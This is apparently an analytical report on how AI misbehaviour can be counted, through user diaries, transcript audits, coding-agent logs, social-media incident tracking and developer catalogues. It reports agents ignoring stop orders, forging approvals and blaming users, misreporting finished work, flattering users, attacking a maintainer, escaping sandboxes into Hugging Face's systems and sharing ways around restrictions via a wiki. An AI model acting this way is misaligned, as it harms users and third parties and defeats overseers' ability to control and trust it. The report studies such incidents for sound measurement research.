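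The button only marked the time, so participants could carry on working. Afterwards, they watched 20-second video clips centred on each undo, erase or button press and explained to a partner what had been happening. They pressed the button about three times each in 15 minutes. Castillo and Hartson's students also filed about three reports each, but in sessions of about an hour. The tasks were different, but people probably reported more often because it took only one click.

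The clips revealed 95 distinct problems. Undo and erase together revealed 74 of them, including 23 of the 25 severe ones. Participants reported the other 21 only with the button. Of the 324 usable clips, 64 showed no problem. Nearly all of those came from erasing, which people also did to remove temporary guide lines or stray edges from normal drawing.

These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works. The 25 severe problems are only those found through at least one of the three signals, so a severe problem that prompted no undo, erase or report would be missing from the total. The researchers also counted a problem as found by undo if it appeared in the same clip as an undo, even if the two were unrelated.

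The most useful finding for an AI diary is that when people explained why they had not pressed the button, they most often said they had blamed themselves and not the software. They gave this reason in 30 of the 52 cases where they offered one. In another 16 they thought the problem was too minor, and in only six had they forgotten. The experimenters had told participants repeatedly that the software was being tested and that they should ignore the question of blame. Reminders to press the button might have recovered the six forgotten reports, but not the 30 withheld because of self-blame.

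AI users can do things similar to undo, such as restoring an earlier version of a file, stopping an agent in the middle of a task, asking for a new answer or repeating an instruction. Software could record these actions and show users questions about them at the end of the day, so users would no longer have to remember the incident or decide on the spot whether it counted.

Users would still have to notice that something was wrong before they undid it. A misplaced wall in SketchUp is visible at once, but a false claim that the tests passed gives the user no reason to undo anything. A diary that relied on undo would therefore favour a model that conceals its misbehaviour, just as ordinary reports do.

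False alarms would also be more common in everyday use. Akers and colleagues gave participants exact drawings to copy, to keep them from changing their minds about what they wanted. People working on their own projects often change their minds, and a programmer who discards an agent's code may have had a better idea. The researchers advised against applying their results outside the laboratory.

### Diaries of AI use

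Diaries of AI use have so far been useful mainly for learning how people work with models. Arzberger and colleagues' "Misalignment Diary", for example, supplied material for design workshops. The four-day diary in *One Is Not Enough* had ten participants aged 23 to 29, all of whom already used at least two models regularly. The researchers paid each participant about $35, collected 129 entries and interviewed everyone afterwards.

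Participants were supposed to make an entry every time they used a model, which would make the diary a measure of exposure. But they averaged only about three entries a day, and the published spread of the counts implies that nobody made more than 23 in four days. Yet one participant described a "huge" volume of use that cost more than $10 a day. Participants may have made one entry for a whole conversation or skipped some uses, so researchers could not safely count interactions from these entries.

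The study was also too small to count misbehaviour, though that was not its purpose. If each entry stood for one interaction, and a model misbehaved in 2% of interactions, the 129 interactions would include between two and three misbehaviours on average. At a sensitivity of 20%, participants would log an average of about 0.5 misbehaviours, and there would be a 60% chance that they logged none.

The diary does show that it would be hard to compare models from ordinary use, because participants gave different models different jobs. One used a fast, cheap model for everyday questions and the most capable one available for work, where mistakes wasted more time. Another used ChatGPT for essay ideas and then Claude to polish the essays. If the model used for difficult work has more incident entries, the difficulty of the work may be the reason.

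Checking also differed between models. When an answer had to be reliable, four participants checked it with a second model. One used Gemini to look for evidence for ChatGPT's answers, then took the evidence back to ChatGPT. Someone who does this is more likely to notice a false statement by ChatGPT than one by a model whose answers they don't check. Their diary would then contain more entries about ChatGPT even if both models made false statements equally often. Giving the same people both models, as suggested earlier, would not remove this difference unless they also checked both equally.

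Three of the ten participants also sometimes blamed themselves for an unsatisfactory answer, as the SketchUp users had, and rewrote their prompt. One compared complaining after a lazy prompt to a bad driver blaming the car. They may often have been right, because a vague request can produce a poor answer without any misbehaviour. But a user who assumes the prompt was at fault could also rewrite a clear instruction that the model had ignored, get a good result and never think of the first attempt as an incident. A diary form that asked what the user had requested and what the model did, but not whose fault it was, would leave that judgement to a reviewer, though it would help only if the user opened it.

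## Transcript audits: failures users do not complain about

Researchers with transcripts of AI conversations can look for failures without relying on user reports, then check whether the user complained. As noted earlier, one such audit found that users gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of AI failures. This figure is different from the share of incidents a diary would miss.

### Where the 79% comes from

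Potts and Sudhof used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users received free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations without identifying details. Potts and Sudhof took the English conversations, removed immediate refusals and conversations labelled as adversarial or explicit, and drew 100,000 of the rest at random.

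Language models did the labelling in two stages. Three models first checked each transcript for 63 signals, 50 about the AI (such as a factual error) and 13 about the user (such as a correction or a sign of frustration). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then read a short summary of the signals, without the transcript, and decided whether the conversation contained a failure. It labelled a failure "visible" if the user had reacted to it and "invisible" if not, and labelled conversations with both kinds "mixed".

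Claude found a failure in 62,557 conversations (63%). It labelled 12% of these visible, 79% invisible and 9% mixed. The most common pattern was the "walkaway", in which the conversation stops with the user's problem unsolved and no complaint. Two other patterns were also very common. In a "silent mismatch", the AI gives a plausible answer to a different question from the one the user meant. In a "confidence trap", it states something false with complete confidence and the user accepts it.

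Most of these failures would not belong in an incident diary. An answer to the wrong question is usually a misunderstanding. A confidence trap misleads the user, but the model may simply have been wrong.

The agreement figures are weaker evidence than they look. In a test on 10,000 transcripts, Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read the same summary of signals and gave the same failure label 94% of the time. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.84. This mainly shows that they turned summaries into labels in the same way. When they read the transcripts directly, agreement fell to 86% and kappa to 0.62. For the signals themselves, kappa was only 0.49 for factual errors and 0.55 for missing the user's intent. Potts and Sudhof reviewed transcripts by hand while developing the categories, but their agreement figures compare only models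 with each other, and both models could be wrong.

The 63% failure rate is for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. To update it, Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 exchanges, each with one request and one answer, and had four newer models answer the same requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10% for the new ones. The 41.7% rate is hard to reconcile with the 63% failure rate in the main sample. Conversations with only one request also happened to make up 63% of that sample, so both failure rates can be right only if about 98% of the longer conversations contained a failure. That is possible, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely heavily on either rate.

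Potts and Sudhof add that most of the newer models' failures were still invisible. But no user read the new answers, so nobody could have reacted to them. The re-run is evidence that models now answer better, but it can't show whether users still miss the failures that remain. It also can't show failures that develop over a long conversation, such as an AI contradicting itself.

### Why silence is not a miss rate

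The main sample has a milder form of the same problem. In 63% of conversations, the user made one request and never wrote again, so there was no later message that could contain a complaint. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible.

Users may notice a failure without complaining about it in the conversation. In interviews reported in *Feedback by Design* (2026), people described restarting a conversation that had gone badly or switching to another model, because "one of them will probably solve it". Inexperienced users were especially likely to give up, and some had not known that they could give feedback. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), messages expressing frustration were among the strongest signs that a user would stop engaging with ChatGPT. If those users had left one message earlier, their transcripts would have contained no complaint.

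People who leave a conversation without complaining can still record the problem in a diary. Suppose 100 conversations contain failures and, as in WildChat, users reacted to at least one failure in 21 of them. If users also noticed the problem in a third of the other 79, they could log failures from about 47 conversations. If they noticed it in none of the 79, they could log 21, and if they noticed it in all of them, 100. We can't tell from the audit which figure is closest. The diary could also cover fewer than 21, because someone who corrects an AI and then gets a good answer may see nothing worth logging.

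In a more recent audit, users seem much more responsive. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from April and May 2026. Anthropic ran its own labelling tool on the conversations and gave the researchers aggregated results. The tool found "friction" in 49.7% of conversations, and users tried to put things right in 78.7% of those.

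The two audits count different problems. Shao and colleagues define friction as anything that slows a user's progress, including the user's own vague requests. A user who is slowed down has a reason to react, but a false answer that the user believes causes no friction. Shao and colleagues found that the model made things up in only 8.3% of the conversations with friction, or about 4% of all conversations. They also could not see users who left the chat.

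The labelling in this audit is also uncertain. Shao and colleagues tested each type of label on ten conversations. The model matched their own judgement 56% of the time at first, and they revised the instructions until it matched on all ten. Because they tested the revisions on the same ten conversations, the perfect score does not show how well the labels work on new ones.

### How skill changes the count

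Skilled users meet different problems from beginners and react to them differently. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, sampled 1,000 WildChat conversations for each month from May 2023 to July 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how skilfully the user worked with the AI in each one, on four levels from minimal to high. After setting aside two large batches of unusual conversations, the researchers had 20,969 left:

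| | Highest fluency | Lowest fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a sign of failure | 64% | 24% |
| Share of those failures that were visible | 59% | 12% |
| Share that were invisible | 22% | 86% |
| Average task complexity, from 1 to 5 | 3.1 | 1.5 |

Fluent users had more failures partly because they gave the AI harder tasks. When Potts and Sudhof controlled for task complexity, conversation length and subject, greater fluency was associated with more success.

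Long conversations also give the AI more chances to fail. If one request in ten fails, a conversation with three requests has a 27% chance of containing a failure and one with ten requests has a 65% chance, even though the AI is equally reliable in both. This is a reason for a diary study to measure exposure by counting requests rather than conversations.

Fluent users also reacted to a larger share of the failures they met, which widens the gap in visible failures. In 100 conversations, the most fluent users would have about 38 visible failures and the least fluent about three. That is 13 times as many, although the total number of failures differs by a factor of less than three. If people logged exactly the failures they react to in the chat, a model used by experts would look far worse than the same model used by beginners.

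However, part of the link between fluency and visible failures comes from the method. Sonnet rated fluency from the same transcripts, counting repeated refinement as a sign of fluency and passive acceptance as a sign against it. A user who corrected a mistake therefore made the failure visible and probably got a higher fluency rating. The earlier experiment with planted programming faults is better evidence that skill improves detection, because everyone got the same number of faults. A diary study could avoid this problem by testing participants' skill before they start.

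In the audit of 100,000 conversations, visible failures were most overrepresented in software development, while silent mismatches were common in creative writing. Potts and Sudhof suggest that programmers can check the result and tend to object when it is wrong. A model used mainly for coding could therefore collect more diary entries than one used mainly for writing, even if both failed equally often.

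### Misbehaviour that users like

Some misbehaviour goes unreported because users welcome it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged every poster to be at fault. On average, the models cleared the poster in 51% of cases.

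The researchers then tested how people respond to such answers. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read an AI answer that either took their side or did not. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, over eight rounds of messages. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

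In both experiments, people who received the flattering answers rated them 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the AI again for similar questions. They also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. In the live conversations, they were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends than the other group. Yet both groups described their AI as objective or fair about equally often. A diary keeper who thinks an answer is objective has no reason to log it as misleading.

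These results may overstate how much people like flattery. The comparison model in the live experiment had instructions to treat users' actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so people may have been reacting partly to its criticism. Each person also saw only one kind of answer. Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences might change once people can recognise the flattery, and a diary in which the same people use two models might help them recognise it.

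The GPT-4o update of April 2025 did well in OpenAI's user tests but drew a public backlash for its flattery after release. A diary might have revealed the problem sooner, because each complaint stays on record however many other users approve. But the entries would have come from people who disliked the flattery, not from those it misled.

A diary begun just before the April update might also have made the earlier version of GPT-4o look harmless, because users might have noticed the sudden change without questioning the behaviour they were used to. The November 2024 version already sided with posters whom Reddit readers judged to be in the wrong, and Cheng and colleagues took the flattering answers for their first experiment from it.

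Users' ratings of real conversations differ between harm they come to regret and harm they never recognise. As described earlier, Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users gave more thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations that could distort their beliefs, values or actions. Where the transcripts showed signs that distortion had actually happened, ratings were still above average if users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average if the AI had distorted their value judgements or actions.

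The researchers attribute this to the regret that often appears in the second group's transcripts. For example, some users sent a partner or relative a message the AI had drafted and later told the AI that "it wasn't me". By contrast, most users who had come to believe a conspiracy theory with the AI's encouragement still believed it. The low ratings in the regret group result partly from the method, since the researchers used regret as one way to identify the harm. Even so, the same would probably be true of a diary, where the regretted message could appear, perhaps days later, but the false belief would not.

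In Sharma and colleagues' ratings data, the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions grew between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not say whether the AI had become worse. Models may have made fewer basic mistakes, so users had fewer of those to rate and other conversations made up a larger share. Similarly, the share of diary entries about deception could grow only because users had fewer deleted files to report.

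### When users correct coding agents

Users of coding agents often complain. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. They pushed back after 45.7% of turns by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure.

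Much of this correction is probably just users adjusting the output until they get what they want. A language model rated each session's success from 0 to 100, and 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50. If users logged in a diary every time they had to correct an agent, real misbehaviour would be hard to find among the routine adjustments.

Even users who frequently correct an agent can miss hidden problems. Baumann and colleagues ran a security scanner on the code that developers saved. It found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per thousand lines where the agent had written nearly all the code, and 0.15 where the developer and the agent had shared the work. Yet users pushed back at about the same rate in both kinds of session. Most vulnerabilities are presumably honest errors, but like a false report, they give the user nothing obvious to object to.

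Tang and colleagues counted user corrections much more strictly. A language model had to support each episode with quotations from the conversation, and a second pass rejected 46% of the candidates. This left 16,118 episodes in their 20,574 sessions. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% genuine. Agents had broken an explicit instruction in 38% of the episodes and misreported their own work in 23%, and in some they did both. These two categories come closest to misbehaviour, though they include honest errors. Another 18% involved faulty code.

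These proportions depend on what people mention. Tang and colleagues point out that a developer may fix a small bug in the editor, leaving no trace in the conversation, whereas developers tend to complain when the AI breaks an instruction. A diary could have the same bias and under-record the small bugs that users fix themselves.

Users may also catch fewer failures when they delegate more. Tang and colleagues found 132 episodes per thousand user messages when people used an agent inside a code editor, where they tend to collaborate closely, and 51 per thousand when people used agents from the command line, where they tend to hand over larger tasks. Either the delegated work went better or users saw less of what went wrong. We can't tell which from the logs, because the two groups also used different agents for different tasks. But when an agent did cause damage, the damage reached systems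 outside the project in 7.8% of command-line cases and 1.6% of editor cases.

Even in largely the same data, the rate of trouble depends heavily on the definition. Most of Tang and colleagues' command-line sessions came from an earlier release of SWE-chat. Yang and colleagues also used SWE-chat for their audit of agents' work reports. Baumann and colleagues cite a further audit of it, by the research lab Transluce, which looked for agents overselling their success:

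| Audit | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | User pushback in Claude Code sessions | After 46% of turns |
| Tang and colleagues | Episodes of user correction in command-line sessions | 5 per 100 user messages |
| Yang and colleagues | Work reports with a false or unsupported claim | 37% of reports |
| Transluce | Overselling of success | 1.8% of sessions |

The last two rows both concern agents giving a false impression of their work, but one figure is about 20 times the other. Yang and colleagues included wrong counts and unproven technical explanations, many of which would be honest errors. A diary study that asked about "false reports" without a stricter definition could produce a figure anywhere between the two.

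An auditor's instructions also affect how many failures it finds. Yang and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims in a set of reports that people had already checked. It found 60% of them when given a simple request and 87% when given a guide to the common types. If researchers audited unlogged sessions to correct a diary's count, their correction would also depend on the instructions they gave the auditor.

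These studies also allow a rough comparison of how often agents misreport their work and how often users object. Yang and colleagues began with 1,221 cases in which Tang and colleagues had found a user objecting to an agent's account of its work. If all of these came from the 5,785 SWE-chat sessions in Tang and colleagues' data, users objected in at most 21% of sessions. In a separate sample of 500 sessions, Yang and colleagues checked no more than one report per session and found an unfaithful claim in 162, or 32%. On these figures, users raised no objection in at least a third of the sessions with an unfaithful report. The true share could be higher, because one session can contain several objections and several reports, or lower, if Tang and colleagues' strict method missed many objections.

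Users who did object had often seen something that contradicted the agent's report. One agent passed 225 tests, sent its changes to the wrong repository and reported "Done". The user questioned this because the web page for the proposed change still showed conflicts. Without seeing those conflicts, the user would probably have had nothing to write in a diary.

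## Incidents that users post in public

Some people who catch an AI system misbehaving post a screenshot of it. Researchers can collect these posts without recruiting anyone, and the posts come from far more people than a diary study could enrol. But researchers don't know how many people used the system, how many had a problem or how many of those didn't post about it. The Loss of Control Observatory counts incidents by collecting such posts. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, runs it with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

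### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

Shaffer Shane and colleagues developed the Observatory's method to find scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that the user or developer did not intend, and related behaviour such as openly ignoring an instruction. They searched X for posts made between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. A post had to mention AI, contain either a term suggesting scheming or an expression of shock or fear, and include an image or a link to a shared conversation.

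| Stage | Posts or incidents left |
|---|---|
| Keyword search on X | 3,391,950 posts |
| Screening by a cheap language model | 183,420 posts |
| Score of at least 5 out of 9 from Claude Opus 4.6 | 895 posts |
| Removal of duplicates | 698 incidents |

The screening model had instructions to keep borderline posts. Claude read each post together with the text in its screenshots, with instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt. A score of 3 means an ordinary error is at least as likely as scheming. A score of 5 means the evidence is clear and an ordinary error is less likely, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the post's credibility is in some doubt.

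To remove duplicates, software grouped posts with similar descriptions. It then merged groups that involved the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, if their wording was similar enough. The researchers also checked 14 viral incidents by hand. This process can miss duplicates or merge separate incidents, such as two people's agents deleting files in similar ways a month apart.

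In one of the 698 incidents, an agent with access to a user's email deleted or archived hundreds of messages despite repeated orders to stop. In another, Claude wrote itself a message authorising the release of a website, released the site and then told the user that they had sent the message. Only one incident scored 8, and none scored 9. In the incident that scored 8, an agent offered code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent published a blog post attacking him.

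Some of the most damaging incidents may have been accidents. Google's coding tool Antigravity, asked to clear a cache, deleted everything on a user's drive, including years of photographs. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that poor understanding of instructions may explain cases like this better than scheming.

### How many of the 698 are real

Of the 698 incidents, 516 (74%) scored exactly 5, the lowest score that counted. Had the researchers required a 6, they would have reported 182. The total therefore depends heavily on how well Claude distinguished a 4 from a 5.

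The count of 895 high-scoring posts is also reliable only if Claude very rarely passed a post wrongly, because it had so many to reject. If it wrongly passed one in 1,000 of the 183,420 posts it screened, about 183 of the 895 would be false. At one in 200, the number of false posts would be about 917, which is more than the total of 895.

The researchers tested Claude on 52 posts, some of which contained examples of the behaviours they were looking for. Two experts scored each post, and Claude agreed with their consensus slightly more than they agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). This shows that Claude could apply the scoring guide about as well as a person, but 52 posts are too few to show that it made fewer than one mistake in a thousand. Even if all 52 had been free of misbehaviour and Claude had rejected every one, its error rate could still have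 been as high as 5.6% at the usual 95% confidence level. Researchers would need about 3,000 such posts without a mistake to show a rate below 0.1%.

Checking the posts that passed would take less work. If people reviewed a random 100 of the 895 posts and judged 80 to be genuine, they could estimate the precision at between about 71% and 87%. Shaffer Shane and colleagues reviewed incidents by hand, but they focused on the highest-scoring ones and on particular behaviours, so the 516 borderline incidents probably got the least attention.

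The researchers also instructed Claude to mark down jokes, promotional posts and implausible screenshots, and to identify experiments so that they could exclude them. They accept that some false reports will have got through. They recommend using links to shared conversations where possible, because users can doctor a screenshot but not a shared link. If a use of the data requires more certainty, they suggest contacting the poster.

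A genuine transcript can still mislead if its main evidence is the AI's own confession. In one published example, an agent recommended a design that kept it in a central role, then admitted to a "control bias" when the user confronted it. A model that tends to agree with its user may accept whatever motive the user suggests, so although the transcript shows the recommendation, the confession is weak evidence of why the agent made it.

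Some people also benefit from dramatic stories about AI. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) reports interviews with investigators who use public sources. One of them warned that stories of AI systems "going rogue" may reflect companies' commercial interests as much as what the systems did. The example was a social network supposedly populated by AI agents, where later analysis suggested that people ran or directed a significant proportion of the accounts.

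### What the rise could mean

The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month of the study to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed screening rose 1.7-fold, and the number of posts combining AI with any negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the daily counts differed far too much for chance to explain, but a significance test can't identify the cause.

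False reports alone are unlikely to explain the rise. Even if all 65 incidents in the first month were false, the error rate would have been 0.21% of screened posts. The same rate in the last month would produce about 111 false incidents, leaving more than 200 unexplained. Errors could account for the rest only if Claude had become more error-prone, perhaps because people had started posting more convincing screenshots.

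The increase in genuine incidents is the product of four changes: in how much people use AI agents, in how often the agents misbehave per use, in the share of misbehaviours that users recognise, and in the share of those that they post with clear evidence. Different combinations can produce the same rise, as these invented figures show:

| Change from first month to last | If use doubled | If use tripled |
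|---|---|---|
| Use of agents | × 2 | × 3 |
| Misbehaviours per use | × 1.26 | × 0.84 |
| Share that users recognise | × 1.3 | × 1.3 |
| Share of those that users post | × 1.5 | × 1.5 |
| Incidents counted | × 4.9 | × 4.9 |

Agents got worse by about a quarter if use doubled, but better by about a sixth if it tripled. The researchers had no figures for use, but they list many new models and agent products from those five months, including the open-source agent framework OpenClaw.

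Growth in use makes it harder to tell whether agents behave worse than before, but a government that wants to know how much trouble agents are causing in total would want to include it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues seem to have this difference in mind when they write that their data can indicate whether incidents are becoming more prevalent, but not reliably whether models are becoming more inclined to scheme. Even tracking prevalence this way assumes that people's readiness to post stays about the same.

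Dividing the 4.9-fold rise by the 1.7-fold rise in screened posts, which leaves a rise of about 2.9-fold, is meant to account for changes in posting. It removes growth that affects all such posts equally, such as growth from greater public interest in AI or more activity on X. But it doesn't remove growth in the kinds of use that produce the best evidence. For example, an agent that deletes files leaves a log that the user can photograph, while a chatbot's evasive answer can usually be interpreted in several ways.

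Suppose that 1 in 1,000 screened posts about chatbots counts as an incident, compared with 35 in 1,000 posts about agents, and that neither share ever changes:

| | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened posts about chatbots | 30,000 | 45,600 | × 1.5 |
| Screened posts about agents | 1,000 | 7,800 | × 7.8 |
| All screened posts | 31,000 | 53,400 | × 1.7 |
| Incidents from chatbot posts | 30 | 46 | × 1.5 |
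| Incidents from agent posts | 35 | 273 | × 7.8 |
| All incidents | 65 | 319 | × 4.9 |

These invented figures match both published increases. They require a steep rise in posts about agents, but that could come entirely from more people using agents. If agents do misbehave more, though, people will write more posts about it, including many that score below 5, and dividing by the growth in those posts would hide part of the real change.

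Changes in reporting also affect the number of posts more than the number of diary entries, because users post so few incidents. If diary keepers log 20% of misbehaviours, better reporting can raise the count at most fivefold, but if users post only one misbehaviour in 1,000, posting one more per 1,000 doubles the count.

### The later figures

The Observatory's later counts did not keep rising at the earlier pace. *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, cites a CLTR update of 28 August that gave 158 incidents for June and 306 for July. The total had reached 1,664 by 9 August.

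June was an unusually low starting point for the near-doubling in July that headlines focused on. The average was 10.0 incidents a day in the last month of the original study, 5.3 in June and 9.9 in July. It reached a record 11.3 in the 30 days to 7 August, only 8% above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. If the Observatory was still collecting and scoring posts in the same way, the rate fell by about half and then recovered.

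This could mean that agents had become better behaved, if people were using them much more in July than in March. Or the novelty of posting about them may have worn off. The Observatory warns that its figures depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to discuss problems openly, according to the Ukrainian news report *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (InternetUA, 2026).

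AI misbehaviour also received a lot of publicity in July. On 21 July, OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face published a detailed timeline six days later. The Observatory's figures imply that there were 32 more incidents in the first seven days of August than in the first eight days of July. People who had read about the break-in may have been quicker to recognise misbehaviour and post about it. But the models may also have changed, since GPT-5.6 deleted users' home directories in July.

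Researchers could try to separate these explanations. Publicity should increase posts about many companies' models and prompt people to post about incidents from weeks earlier, whereas a faulty release should mainly increase posts about one model and recent events. Severity is another clue. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that the Observatory was rating a growing proportion of cases as more severe. If publicity had mainly encouraged people to post trivial cases, that proportion should have fallen. This is some evidence that the incidents themselves were changing, although severity could also have risen because people were giving agents more access to their files and accounts.

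The Observatory says its figures probably understate the problem, because an incident is counted only if someone notices it, recognises that it matters and posts it on X. The figures surely do understate the number of incidents. But Eastern Eye reports that software developers posted most of the 2026 cases. Developers may encounter more misbehaviour than other people because they use agents heavily, so we can't tell from the posts whether a typical user's risk is higher or lower than they suggest.

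### What happened with drug reactions

Shaffer Shane and colleagues defend their use of unverified reports by comparing it with the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients can report suspected reactions to medicines. The regulator can't be sure that every report is correct but still learns from them as a group. The comparison is a good one because Yellow Card reports and posts on X are both voluntary, may be wrong about the cause, and don't show how many people used the drug or the AI without trouble.

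Most adverse drug reactions go unreported. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies that estimated the unreported share. The median was 94%, a sensitivity of 6%. In studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85%.

Reports can also surge when a drug's active ingredient has not changed. In 2007, the maker of a thyroid medicine sold in New Zealand changed the tablets' appearance and inactive ingredients. *Thyroxine* (Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, 2009) describes how reports of side effects went from 14 in 30 years to more than 1,400 in 18 months, amid heavy media coverage. The yearly rate rose roughly 2,000-fold. Some patients may really have reacted differently to the new tablets, but hardly enough to explain an increase that large. A 4.9-fold rise in posts about AI is small by comparison, so changes in reporting could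 plausibly account for it.

The same kind of reporting has also caught real dangers. In 1999, US health authorities suspended the use of a new rotavirus vaccine after receiving 15 reports of intussusception, a dangerous bowel blockage, in vaccinated infants. Trials before the vaccine's approval were too small to show whether it caused the condition. *Intussusception among Infants Given an Oral Rotavirus Vaccine* (Murphy and colleagues, 2001) later compared affected infants with similar healthy ones and estimated one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated. Researchers could not have calculated that figure from the reports, although the reports prompted the investigation.

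Drug regulators can look for such warnings without knowing how many people took each drug. They divide the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular reaction by the same share for all other drugs. The result is called the proportional reporting ratio. Suppose 40 of 100 posted incidents about one AI model involve forged approvals, compared with 60 of 600 incidents about other models. The ratio is 40% divided by 10%, or 4, so forged approvals by that model would be worth testing for.

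A general surge in posts about the model would not change this ratio if it affected every kind of incident equally. But publicity about forged approvals in particular would raise it, and so would a fall in the model's other misbehaviour. For example, if the developer stopped the model from deleting files, forged approvals would make up a larger share of its remaining incidents even if their number had not risen.

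### What posts are good for

Public posts, like diaries, are most useful for finding out what kinds of misbehaviour occur, though rare and well-hidden kinds may be missing. Zhong and colleagues, for example, used their 290 public reports mainly to work out how coding agents come to damage files.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues likewise treat individual incidents as proof that behaviours known from laboratory tests also occur in real use. In one incident, Google's Gemini, which was restricted to planning, reportedly started a second agent that had permission to change the code. Other posts were a source of ideas for new experiments. In some, models mistook a real conversation for a test and adjusted their answers, so researchers could test whether models behave worse when they make this mistake.

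A behaviour's absence from the posts is much weaker evidence than its presence. The researchers found no case of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, because ordinary users don't run such tests. They also found no clear case of a model's written reasoning misrepresenting how it had reached its answer, which they suggest may be too subtle for users to notice.

Databases built from news stories contain different incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database, a public database that draws heavily on news reports, included only a small fraction of their cases. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the database added 148 incidents of all kinds from May to July 2026, while the Observatory counted 464 of the narrower kind it tracks in June and July alone. Some overlap between two such sources can help researchers estimate how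 many incidents both missed.

The databases also count in different units. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses AI to classify news stories. In OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, the monitor counted the news of the Observatory's July figures as one AI incident, although those figures covered more than 300. Its AI-written explanation also lists injury to people among the harms, whereas the Observatory stressed that most of its cases had caused no significant harm.

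### METR's catalogue

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has collected incidents without using social media. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR found 18 in its own tests of what agents can do, took 24 from developers' published documents and received two anonymously from companies. It believes that most of the 24 happened during real use.

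The catalogue scores each case for how far the agent exceeded its task and how much it did to avoid detection. In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent did both to some degree. In five, it took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked more closely. Users would be least likely to record such cases in a diary or post about them on X.

None of the agents managed to disable monitoring or erase the evidence from the logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases. But an agent that did erase the evidence would be much less likely to appear in the list. METR says it can't rule out far more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

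The catalogue can't be used to rank developers either. Of the 24 published cases, 21 come from system cards, the reports Anthropic issues with new models, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. The gap may only mean that Anthropic's documents describe more incidents in enough detail to include. Ranking developers by these counts would penalise openness, just as ranking models by diary entries could penalise a model that discloses its mistakes.

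### Incidents with no user to report them

Several of the most serious incidents of 2026 did not happen to ordinary users. In the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's production database. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes Hugging Face's reconstructed timeline of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the incident, which no customer could have logged.

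OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026) lists models from Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot, alongside OpenAI's, that took unauthorised actions online during security evaluations. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that a separate British safety evaluation caught agents powered by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models taking such actions.

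Such incidents sometimes leave traces that outsiders find. Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 472* how OpenAI agents that were supposed only to read web pages found a way to write to an obscure German wiki. The agents used the wiki to exchange answers and share ways around their restrictions. Researchers described the episode in detail, and OpenAI later acknowledged it.

Even in everyday use, an AI may harm someone other than its user. The matplotlib agent's blog post targeted a volunteer who had only declined its code, and he made the incident public himself. Eastern Eye describes an agent that, without its user's knowledge, removed another gym member from a waiting list to give its user the place. The user had little reason to notice, and the other member could not see why they had lost their place. A diary study could reach some of these cases by also recruiting people who deal with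 other people's agents, such as volunteers who maintain public software.

Developers can search their own logs, which cover far more activity than users post about. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, relays an Axios report of tens of thousands of incidents at OpenAI and other companies, most of them not known to have caused harm outside the companies. That figure isn't directly comparable with the Observatory's 1,664, because the companies may count minor events in internal testing that no user would see. Developers can find incidents in their logs that users don't notice or post about, but outsiders have to rely on developers to disclose these.

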